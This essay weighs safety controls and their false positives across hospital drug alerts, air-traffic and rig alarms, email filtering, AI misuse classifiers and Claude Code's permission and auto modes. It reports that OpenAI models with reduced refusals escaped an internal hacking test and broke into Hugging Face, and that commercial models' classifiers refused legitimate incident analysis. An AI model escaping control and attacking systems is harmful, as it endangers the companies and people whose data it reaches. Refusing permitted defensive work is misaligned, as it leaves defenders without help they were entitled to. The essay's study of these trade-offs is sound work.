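| Kidney function | 97% | 13% | 12 |
| Dose | 97% | 56% | 54 |
| Drug interaction | 92% | 18% | 17 |
| Drug allergy | 84% | 17% | 14 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2% | 86% | 2 |

Doctors overrode 97% of both kidney and dose alerts, but they made more than four times as many mistakes when overriding dose alerts. Many of the kidney alerts were for routine doses of potassium or magnesium, so the hospital could have removed those with little risk. Removing the dose alerts because they had the same override rate would have been a serious error.

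The share of overrides that are wrong is also misleading by itself. Doctors almost always followed the alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and the few overrides were nearly all mistakes. We should expect this from a good alert, because its warnings are nearly always right. A more selective system, tested on 52,654 outpatient prescriptions, had an override rate of only 39%, but reviewers judged 98% of those overrides inappropriate. The outpatient system would look far safer by override rate alone, but it had 38 wrong overrides per 100 alerts, compared with 16 across all the Boston alerts.

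For the same reason, overrides at a hospital with a 90% override rate could cause little harm or a lot. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If doctors override 900 of every 1,000 alerts, between 29 and more than 800 of those overrides could be wrong. If five in every 100 wrong overrides caused an extra injury, roughly the gap at the Massachusetts centre, the hospital would have one or two extra injuries per 1,000 alerts at the low end and about 40 at the high end. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed what happened to patients.

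The same gap affects the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. Judging whether that rate is too high would require knowing how many of the approved actions the user should have refused, and how much damage those actions did.

Hospitals seldom have such figures for their own alerts. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* reports 17 answers from people who worked with the alerts in Australian hospitals and were asked how effective they were. Eight answers were negative, seven neutral and two positive, and none included any evidence. A first estimate need not take long. Reviewing 100 random overrides of one type of alert would show the share that were wrong to within about ten percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish the Boston kidney alerts from the dose alerts. Measuring harm takes many more cases, because most wrong overrides injure nobody.

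## What people do when a control blocks legitimate work

Hospital software records each time a doctor overrides an alert, so the hospital can review those overrides. When a control leads people to stop using a tool, the tool's records don't show whether they dropped the task or finished it elsewhere. A control prevents harm if it makes a fraudster give up, but not if the fraudster switches to a tool without safeguards. When the task is legitimate, giving up can be worse than switching tools, particularly if the task was meant to protect other people.

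### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company uses language models to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts, and this triage revealed the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the alerts' severity did not rise as it should have, so nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

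Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events left by the attacker, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The company wrote that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and they blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code.

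The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. They used it to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face did not at first say which models had refused. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back two weeks earlier with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. The Stack quotes the company's warning that "a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier", which a file full of attack commands is unlikely to do even when the request is legitimate.

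Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and had not applied the classifiers it uses on public products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype. The attacking models therefore had few or no safeguards of the kind that had obstructed the defenders.

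That contrast doesn't hold for most attackers, because few of them work inside an AI company with the safeguards off. An outsider who wanted help from the best public models would have had to get past the same classifiers that stopped Hugging Face, or settle for a weaker model. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before an incident, so that they have one ready.

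Because GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own machines, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company. The company had not been looking for this benefit, but it would have been a good reason to use such a model even if the commercial ones had not refused. Moving the work did not obviously make anyone less safe in this case. It did take up investigators' time, though the disclosure does not include a figure. The refusals affected the analysis of the attack and not its detection, but a slow analysis can delay telling customers that someone has their data.

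Others drew broader conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who said that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". She notes that his business is built around open models. She also quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said, "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security." Both were right about this incident, but one incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders or attackers.

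OpenAI added Hugging Face to its verified access programme after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have had another leading model to use, but Anthropic's models would still have refused its requests.

### Complaints and what people did next

Users have complained about over-refusal since Fable 5's launch in June 2026, but complaints don't show that anyone left. AI researchers publicly objected to the model's hidden safeguard, and Anthropic changed it within two days. The security researcher whom Claude refused to help with a worm applied for verified access and got it the same afternoon. Joseph Perla said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, but this is a second-hand account of their intentions, and his model-routing company benefits when customers spread their work across models.

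techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, does describe a switch. The author, a senior engineer, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the author works on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work partway through. The engineer considered applying for verified access and decided against it, objecting to the wait of several days, the identity check and the loss of any exemption from data retention. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, running on a European hosting service, then confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the fix.

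Anthropic says that customers don't need verified access to review code or patch known flaws, so the block looks like a false positive under the company's rules. This is less clear if the safeguards reacted to an attempt to prove the flaw was real, because confirming vulnerabilities requires at least the lowest tier of verified access. Either way, the engineer fixed the flaw and Anthropic lost some work to a competitor.

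This case and Hugging Face's are well documented because the people involved found another way to do their work and wrote about it. Someone who was blocked and left a flaw unfixed has less to write about and may not want to publish what happened. We therefore can't use such accounts to estimate how many blocked users switch, how many apply for access and how many give up.

Download counts are also weak evidence that people switch models after a refusal. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites a security company's count of 22 million downloads in 30 days of Hugging Face models with no safety layer. This shows considerable demand, but automated systems can download the same model many times, and people may want such models for reasons unrelated to a refusal elsewhere.

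A provider could measure departures much more directly from its own records by comparing users whose requests scored just above a classifier's blocking threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. The two groups' requests are nearly the same, but the classifier blocked only the first group's. If that group then used the service noticeably less over the following month, the blocks would be the likely reason. The provider would still have to ask the people who left where they went.

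When a control blocks people at work, the tool they switch to determines who receives their employer's data. Hugging Face switched as a company and kept its data on its own machines. But an employee who pastes a blocked request into a personal chatbot account sends the employer's data to a provider that may have no contract with the employer, and the security team has no record of what the employee sent. A survey of how common this is would depend on employees admitting to something they may not be allowed to do. An employer could learn more by checking which AI services staff visit from work devices, though this would miss anyone using a phone.

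### How Claude Code's users loosen their prompts

People who are tired of approval prompts can loosen them in the settings instead of leaving the tool. Bypass mode turns off all permission prompts. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code users as of June 2026.

| What users had done | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
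| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Written some other rule that in practice permits any code | 43% |
| Used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

The 43% had allowed Claude Code to run a programming language, such as Python, without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These users may only have wanted to stop approving the same test script every few minutes, but a rule that covers all Python commands also covers a Python script that deletes their files. If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active command-line users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, then about 97% of those who wrote a shell rule had one that allows practically anything.

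These figures are better evidence than complaints or surveys because they record what people did, but they need careful interpretation. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, and some people use bypass mode in a sandbox, where the agent can do little damage. Anthropic also published the numbers to explain why it was replacing prompts with auto mode. The software company Gusto similarly said it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

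How much protection people lose in bypass mode depends on how well they were reviewing the prompts. In Anthropic's tester study, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If everyone reviewed like those testers, and a quarter of dangerous commands came up in sessions with no prompts, the share stopped would fall to about 10%. For a careful team that stops 80%, it would fall to 60%. Switching off the prompts may therefore have made little difference for most people, but a careful team would lose a lot of protection.

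Loosened settings can also remain after the reason for them is gone. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run, but it leaves them in the user's settings, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who goes back to manual approval for risky work, as one engineer at Gusto does, could therefore still have an old rule allowing all Python commands, and even the most dangerous ones would run without a prompt.

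### The altitude warnings at Guam

Most people who write allow rules are risking their own files, but in the two accidents that follow, an organisation quietened a warning system that protected other people.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. Guam's controllers had software that compared an aircraft's height with the ground below and was designed to warn them on screen and with a sound if the aircraft was too low or soon would be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had switched off those warnings around the airport.

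The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the decision to 1993. The system originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar, and controllers believed that many of its alerts were false. The Guam facility proposed new software that would suppress every alert within 54 miles, and an FAA regional office approved it as a temporary measure. From February 1995, the system gave warnings only in a one-mile-wide ring at the outer edge, less than 4% of the area it was meant to protect. The FAA could not give the NTSB the specific reasons for the change, though the FAA's summary of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, mentions "reliability concerns".

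The temporary measure was still in place two and a half years later. FAA inspectors noticed it in July 1995 but recorded it as "informational", so nobody had to act. The agency installed new software with the same suppression in April 1996, and its inspectors did not mention the problem when they returned in April 1997.

The FAA had good reason to be wary of such arrangements. In 1989, an airliner struck transmission cables near Kansas City's airport, in an area where the FAA had suppressed altitude warnings to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep these areas as small as possible. In January 1994, the NTSB accepted the FAA's response, and the FAA delivered the new software to Guam.

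After the crash, the FAA and the NTSB simulated the original system and found that it would have warned the radar controller 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was long enough for the controller to alert the airport tower, the tower to radio the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it. The captain's fatigue and the airline's poor training contributed to those failures. The board treated the FAA's suppression of the warnings, and its poor management of the system, as contributing to the accident rather than as the main cause.

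A working system might not have saved the flight. The radar controller was still responsible for watching it but had stopped doing so. A separate radar display showed a low-altitude warning from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it, and the controller did not react. That display made no sound, but the suppressed system would have.

The crew also had warnings from an automated voice in the cockpit. When it called out "sink rate", the first officer answered that the sink rate was okay. Twelve seconds before impact, it called out that the aircraft had reached its minimum height. The NTSB calculated that if the captain had started to climb then, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet.

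The FAA adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts and restored full coverage 17 days after the accident. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alerts a day. The FAA could probably have done this years earlier instead of suppressing nearly all alerts.

### The general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that the general alarm, which warns everyone on board, was "inhibited". According to Claims Journal (2010), Williams said the rig's managers wanted to avoid waking the crew at night for false alarms. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that Williams had asked about the setting in 2009, and that he believed a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion.

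The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) repeats the technician's account that the crew routinely inhibited certain gas detectors, which then reported gas to a control panel but sounded no alarm. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* adds that crews inhibit detectors in places such as welding shops, where smoke is normal, and that the officers on the bridge can still see the warning. This was a much milder change than the one at Guam, where the suppressed system showed the controllers nothing, but the rest of the crew depended on someone on the bridge to sound the alarm.

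Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed Williams's account. It released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an inspection report from that April which found that only gas detectors being serviced were inhibited, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company also pointed out that the Coast Guard had inspected the rig seven months before the accident and certified it as compliant, ProgramBusiness reports. Neither point establishes how the crew had set the alarms that night.

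The Coast Guard concluded that the disaster began with the failure to prevent a blowout, in which oil and gas burst out of the well. It listed several failings that made it harder to prevent or limit what followed, including the bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems, poorly maintained electrical equipment, and a lack of training.

Several of the gas alarms did go off on the bridge, but nobody there shut down the engines, which may have ignited the gas. The crew had no training or procedure that told them when to do so. The Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

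The 11 people who died were last seen close to the blowout, on or near the drill floor or around the pits and pumps for drilling mud. An earlier general alarm might have given people elsewhere on the rig time to move, including several of the injured, who were in the galley, the laundry or the corridors.

These accidents show that suppressing an alarm can contribute to a disaster, but not how often it does, because investigators seldom look into a suppressed alarm that harmed nobody. After the Guam crash, the FAA checked 192 altitude warning systems around the United States and reported that all but two were working properly, so Guam was probably not typical.

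### Who a strict control still stops

Defenders of strict misuse classifiers can reasonably reply that some people who want to do harm won't look for another model or won't be able to use one. Even if many do switch, the control can still prevent much of the harm.

How much harm the classifier prevents depends on what share of malicious users switch to an alternative and how useful it is to them. If 60% switch to a model that is half as useful for their purpose, they can do about 30% of the harm that the blocked group would otherwise have done, so the classifier prevents about 70%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

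| Malicious users who switch | Harm prevented if the alternative is half as useful | Harm prevented if it is equally useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 85% | 70% |
| 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 90% | 55% | 10% |

The percentages are invented, and people who switch may differ from those who don't. A professional criminal has more reason to find another model than someone acting on impulse, and could do more damage with it. The engineer who moved to GLM 5.3 argues that criminals already use models without safeguards. Some do, but the table shows that a classifier could still be worthwhile even if most do.

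Open-weight models are a useful alternative for some tasks but not others. They were good enough to analyse the Hugging Face attack and to confirm a flaw in one engineer's product. Blocking requests like those slows defenders and prevents little harm. Blocking makes more sense for work that only the strongest commercial models can do. Sacks argued that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. That is a fair objection to some blocks, but it doesn't apply to tasks that Chinese models do badly.

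A provider has some advantages that nobody has with a downloaded model, even one that is equally good. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that an AI company can suspend an attacker's account or report the attacker to the police. (Platformer also has an interest here, because its columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic.) This supports keeping strong models under a provider's control, but it doesn't always support blocking more requests, because the provider can no longer watch or report a malicious user who has left for an open-weight model. Answering a borderline request and monitoring what the user does next may sometimes protect the public better than refusing.

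Strict controls also stop legitimate users who can't switch. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model on the company's own machines during an attack, but a small business may have nobody who can do that. It could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, as the engineer dealing with the security flaw did, but that would send its attack logs, and any passwords in them, to another firm. False positives are therefore likely to do the most harm to businesses with little in-house expertise.

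The reply is much weaker for approval prompts and alarms, because the person they annoy is usually not the threat. A misuse classifier that drives away a fraudster may at least have slowed the fraud. But when an altitude warning irritates controllers so much that the FAA suppresses it, passengers lose its protection and no attacker has been slowed.

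## Which adjustable settings keep the protection in place

At Guam, a change meant to stop false altitude warnings stopped nearly all the true ones too. Other organisations have loosened noisy controls and kept much of the protection. The outcome seems to depend on how they loosen the control, and six properties of a setting could make a difference:

- Narrow scope: the change quietens only the alerts that caused the trouble.
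- Expiry: the change ends unless someone renews it.
- A record: other people can see who changed what.
- A fixed limit: nobody can loosen the control beyond a certain point.
- Reversible false positives: if the control blocks something harmless, someone can undo the block.
- Control by whoever bears the harm: the person who can loosen the control is the one a miss would hurt.

All six sound sensible, as did the Philadelphia hard stop that delayed four patients' treatment, so we should check what happened when people could change their controls. Email filtering has the fullest history of this.

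### Email filters and lists of trusted senders

A mail filter scores each incoming message on signs such as its wording, links and sender. Paul Graham, a programmer, argued in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that for most people, missing a legitimate email is about ten times as bad as receiving spam. His filter therefore counted words from legitimate mail double, and treated a message as spam only if the calculated probability that it was spam was above 90%. With that ten-to-one ratio, minimizing expected harm gives almost the same threshold, 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

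Phishing can do more harm than ordinary spam, because one stolen password can let an attacker into a whole company. Microsoft's filter for Office 365 has separate verdicts for bulk mail, spam, phishing, high-confidence phishing and malware. For the less certain verdicts, each customer's administrator chooses an action, such as moving the message to the junk folder or to quarantine, a holding area. Administrators also decide how long to keep quarantined mail and whether to notify the recipient.

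False positives can be recovered from both the junk folder and quarantine, because both keep the message. People can look in their own junk folders, while by default only administrators can release malware and high-confidence phishing from quarantine. Microsoft's *Secure by default* justifies this by citing the company's own data that users are 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder than in quarantine.

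Much of that gap probably comes from the lock, since people can't easily click on a message they can't open. It also makes mistakes harder to notice. Someone expecting a job application may find it in the junk folder, but may never learn that it went to quarantine. Microsoft calls the false-positive rate for high-confidence phishing "low" without giving a number. At a company that receives 50,000 legitimate messages a day, a rate of one in a million would mean one wrongly quarantined message every 20 days, and a rate of one in 10,000 would mean five a day.

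Corrections can reduce those mistakes over time. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft 365's new security model*, the filter learns from messages that users mark as junk or move out of the junk folder. It gives somewhat more weight to reports that a quarantined message was safe.

Many administrators instead used lists of allowed senders, which let a sender's mail through even when the filter flags it. Suppose a supplier's invoices keep landing in junk, so the administrator allows the supplier's whole domain. The invoices now arrive, but so does phishing from any account an attacker steals at the supplier. Allowing the domain also doesn't correct the filter's original mistake.

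*Mastering Configuration in Defender for Office 365* (Saini, 2021) describes how Microsoft stopped honouring allow lists for high-confidence phishing, as it already had for malware, because it decided the lists "were causing more harm than good". Microsoft began in December 2020 and dealt with one type of override at a time. By April 2021 the change covered administrators' lists of allowed senders, domains and network addresses, as well as the "safe senders" that individuals choose in Outlook.

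Microsoft left mail flow rules until last. Administrators write these rules to handle messages that meet set conditions, and they accounted for roughly 60% of the high-confidence phishing that overrides let through. That figure overstates the danger the rules caused, because it includes mail that was let through on purpose. Companies send their staff fake phishing as training, and security teams want mailboxes that receive everything. Microsoft therefore planned a dedicated setting for those two uses in July 2021, a month before it was due to stop honouring the rules.

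Customers kept some control. In its notice of the change, reproduced by Petri, Microsoft said that allow lists would still work for ordinary spam and phishing verdicts. This distinction is sensible because if nearly all high-confidence verdicts are correct, nearly every override of one is a mistake, whereas customers have more reason to overrule a verdict that is often wrong.

However, this limit applies only when a customer's mail goes directly to Microsoft. If the mail passes through another company's filter first, the customer's allow lists and mail flow rules can still deliver high-confidence phishing.

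Neither Saini nor Microsoft's current policy gives the number of stolen accounts before and after the change. Microsoft could see which malicious messages the lists had let through, so its judgement deserves some weight, but the company also sells the filter. Without those numbers, nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much harm the policy prevented or how much legitimate mail it blocked.

### Drug alerts sorted by severity or role

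Hospitals that want fewer ignored drug alerts can sort them by severity, so that alerts for the most dangerous combinations look different or are harder to dismiss. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same interaction-checking software. One displayed alerts in tiers and the other showed them all alike. Together, the two centres produced 71,350 alerts over a year.

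| | Alerts in tiers | Alerts all alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is weak evidence that doctors were paying attention, because the centre with tiers used hard stops for the most severe alerts. The moderately severe alerts make a fairer comparison, and doctors at the centre with tiers accepted nearly three times as many of those too. But the two centres had different doctors and patients, so tiers may not explain the whole difference.

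Later reviews disagree about whether tiers raise acceptance. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and excluded hard stops because they wanted to know what doctors do when they have a choice. Tiers did not appear to raise acceptance, and neither did requiring a reason for an override or offering a shortcut to the correct dose. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, lists three studies in which acceptance was higher with tiers or for more severe alerts. In one, acceptance at the time of prescribing rose fourfold, but the hospital had also changed how alerts looked and which patients each alert applied to.

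In the review by Hussain and colleagues, only tailoring alerts by role appeared to help, for example by sending some to a pharmacist, who then advises the doctor. The reviewers suggest that doctors may take advice better from a colleague, and that delegation spares their attention. But only four of the 22 studies in this comparison sent alerts to pharmacists, and those alerts covered areas such as antibiotic use and doses for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors may find advice on those topics more useful, which could also explain the result. Role tailoring can also shift the fatigue to pharmacists, who at UCSF already received five times as many alerts a month as doctors.

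Hospitals can also turn off all alerts of one severity level. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that raised any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of alerts accepted rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%.

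Even that small rise may not mean that doctors paid more attention. Among orders with a single alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the number that doctors accepted fell from 398 to 175. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would produce these figures without any change in behaviour. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly, so reducing interaction alerts did not make doctors more responsive to other warnings.

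The change also removed some alerts that doctors had been acting on. Bayview may have been right to accept that loss to avoid thousands of interruptions, but the study did not measure whether patients were harmed. A hospital could lose fewer of these alerts by keeping the intermediate ones that doctors accept most often.

### Whether adjusted hospital systems still catch dangerous orders

The Leapfrog Group, which publishes safety information about American hospitals, tests how much protection remains after hospitals have adjusted their alerts. A hospital enters fictitious patients, each with an age, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, into its working record system. A clinician then places dangerous orders for them and records whether the system warns about each one or blocks it. Experts based almost all of these orders on real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test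 also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren et al., 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals. The average system caught 53.9% of dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018. Hospitals did well on simple checks, such as those for allergies, but much worse on checks that compare a drug with the patient's diagnoses or laboratory results.

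These scores don't show whether local adjustments caused the misses, because the software might have been unable to catch those orders anyway. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested one widely used drug-alert product with every alert switched on, and compared the results with those from the same product in hospitals. The hospital figures are averages for 2018.

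| Type of dangerous order | Every alert on | As hospitals had set it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 94% | 66% |
| Orders that could kill | 100% | 81% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78% |
| Wrong drug for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Wrong drug for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95% |

Hospitals could raise the severity threshold for interaction alerts, allow larger doses before a warning, and turn off whole groups of alerts. Individual hospitals scored from 24% to 100% overall. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation, so Co and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how hospitals set up the product. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells the product, which gives them an interest in that conclusion.

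Some of the gap has other causes. For example, a system can't warn that a drug would harm a fetus if nobody has recorded the pregnancy. The factory version isn't a realistic goal either, because a hospital that left every alert on would overwhelm its doctors with warnings. But it is hard to see why a hospital would deliberately silence a warning about an order that could kill. *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records* (Bates, Newark and colleagues, 2019) reports that systems gave no alert for 17% of such orders across all hospitals that took the test in 2018.

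Hospitals that alerted on more than one harmless "nuisance" order scored 3.19% higher on the dangerous ones, so some of them may have achieved their good scores by raising more false alarms. But over time, hospitals as a whole raised fewer false alarms without becoming worse at catching dangerous orders. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of nuisance orders that correctly raised no alert rose from 66% to 90%, while the average score on dangerous orders rose from 59% to 66%. Bates and colleagues did not follow a fixed group of hospitals for these averages, and the test's content changed in 2017.

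The last row of the table suggests removing the dangerous option from the order screen. Some hospitals let doctors order vincristine, a cancer drug, only for injection or infusion into a vein, because an injection into the spinal canal can kill. Doctors can't select the spinal route, so the system needs no alert for them to dismiss. This works where an option is wrong for every patient, which is true of few drug combinations.

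The test measures alerts, not injuries, but an earlier study found fewer preventable drug injuries at hospitals with higher scores. Classen and colleagues report the difference as four fewer injuries per 100 admissions for each five-point rise in score, while Co and colleagues report it as 43% fewer. If each five-point rise really cut injuries by 43%, a 20-point rise would prevent about 90% of them, which is hard to believe when doctors override most of the alerts. Hospitals with high scores probably do other things that prevent injuries too.

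### Alarms and exceptions that expire

In refineries and power stations, an operator can "shelve" an alarm, which silences it for a limited time. For example, if a faulty sensor reports a high level in a storage tank every two minutes, the operator can shelve that alarm until the end of the shift and ask a technician to fix the sensor. The control system keeps a list of shelved alarms that the next operator can see. When the time runs out, the alarm comes back automatically.

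The tank has no working high-level alarm in the meantime, so someone has to watch the level another way. An operator could also shelve the same alarm every shift instead of getting the sensor mended. Expiry can't prevent that, but it requires someone to decide again each time, and the list makes the repetition easy to spot. At Guam, by contrast, a "temporary" change lasted two and a half years because nothing brought the warnings back.

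Microsoft's replacement for permanent allow lists works in a similar way. An administrator who thinks the filter has blocked a legitimate message submits it to Microsoft, which can create a temporary exception. By default, an exception for a sender, file or link lasts 30 days, while Microsoft learns from it and then either removes or extends it automatically. Exceptions for "spoofed" senders, where one party sends mail in another's name, never expire by default. A company may need such an exception for years if an outside firm sends its newsletters, but someone has to remember to delete it when the contract ends.

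Administrators can also find out what their exceptions let through. Microsoft provides a report of messages that arrived because of an override, and can automatically notify the security team when one of them is malicious. This is more useful than a list of the exceptions, because it shows which ones have let malicious messages through.

### What users and administrators can change in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode ignores broad allow rules because they would let commands skip the automated reviewer. Anthropic counts a rule as broad if it allows every shell command, every script in a language such as Python or Ruby, or any command run through a package manager. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a tool that formats code.

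Anthropic admits that its list of dangerous rules is incomplete. A rule is narrow only if the command it allows can do few things, however short and specific that command is. For example, a rule that allows a single test command is still broad, because the command runs whatever is in the test files, and auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review.

The reviewer can also consider circumstances that a written rule would miss. Before an agent uploads code, the reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since an upload that is routine in one place can be a leak in another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the reviewer checks whether there are any.

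Users can adjust three parts of the reviewer's instructions: which places count as trusted, what to block and what to exempt. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project's own code repository. Anthropic keeps the rest of the instructions the same for everyone, including how the reviewer works out what a command really does and whether the user has authorised it. A company whose harmless uploads keep getting blocked can mark its own storage as trusted without weakening the reviewer's judgement of everything else.

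Some requests should fail however the user phrases them. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which apply even when an employee asks for the action. A prohibition works only if the reviewer recognises the action, and in Anthropic's March tests it missed 5.7% of synthetic leaks.

Administrators can make auto mode the default for everyone or turn it off. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees, which ended the company's reliance on hand-written lists of allowed commands. But a default only determines how a session starts. A user can switch to another mode with Shift+Tab or a menu, and leaving auto mode also restores any broad rules. The prohibitions limit what the agent does in auto mode, so an employee can still get past them by running a prohibited command personally.

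### How the six properties hold up

The properties have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Property | Most relevant result | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow scope | Broad allow lists let phishing through, and removing a whole tier of drug alerts lost some that doctors accepted | Outcomes, without controlled trials |
| Expiry | No comparison of settings with and without it | Design reasoning |
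| A record | Hospitals that repeat the Leapfrog test score higher than newcomers | Weak outcome evidence |
| A fixed limit | Hospitals free to change their alerts miss nearly a fifth of potentially fatal orders | Indirect outcome evidence |
| Reversible false positives | Users click far more malicious links in junk than in quarantine | Outcomes for where to hold mail; otherwise design reasoning |
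| Control by whoever bears the harm | Customers' own allow lists exposed them to phishing | Design reasoning, with some evidence against |

A record helps only if it captures what matters and someone acts on it. FAA inspectors noted the suppressed warnings at Guam, but nobody followed up. Hospital systems record a doctor's reason for an override, but in a study cited by Hussain and colleagues, only 36% of cases in which doctors had said they would monitor the patient showed evidence of monitoring. Hospitals that repeat the Leapfrog test score higher, which is more promising, though hospitals that keep taking a voluntary test may already care more about safety.

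A fixed limit can do harm if it is in the wrong place, as the Philadelphia trial showed. But a hospital group could forbid its hospitals to switch off the warnings for potentially fatal orders and still let doctors override individual warnings. That would close the gap in the Leapfrog results without stopping a doctor who has a good reason to proceed. Microsoft's stricter limit is easier to defend because an administrator can usually recover a blocked email, but nobody can undo a patient's three days without treatment.

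Giving control to whoever bears the harm is less protective than it sounds. The administrators who wrote allow lists were risking their own companies, and many developers who allow all Python commands are risking their own files. Both groups had reason to be careful, but they decided in advance, without seeing the message or command that would later cause the damage. A more useful rule is that someone who would not suffer from a miss should not be able to loosen the control alone, which is why verified access involves a check by the provider.

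### Configuring a coding agent

Suppose an online shop has 40 developers who use Claude Code, and their agents take 10,000 actions that need review each day. At the 0.4% false-positive rate in Anthropic's March tests, auto mode would block 40 harmless actions a day. The company looks through a week of blocks and finds that half come from agents uploading test reports to the company's own cloud storage, which the reviewer treats as an outside destination.

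A developer suggests allowing all Python commands, because a Python script uploads the reports. Auto mode would ignore that rule, and in manual mode it would expose far more than the reports. Instead, the company adds only the private storage folder to the reviewer's trusted places. This should remove about 20 false blocks a day, and the reviewer still checks uploads to anywhere else.

The team responsible for customer data decides what agents may never do. It prohibits them from changing the live customer database or copying customer records elsewhere, even if a developer asks. Developers can add narrow rules for tools that affect only their own project, such as a code formatter. This gives each group control over the harm it would have to deal with.

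Two weeks later, a project needs to move product photographs to a new supplier's storage. The company lists that storage as a trusted destination for ten days. Anthropic's descriptions of auto mode don't mention a timer for such entries, so an administrator records who requested the entry and why, and schedules a job to delete it. If the move takes longer, someone has to request the exception again.

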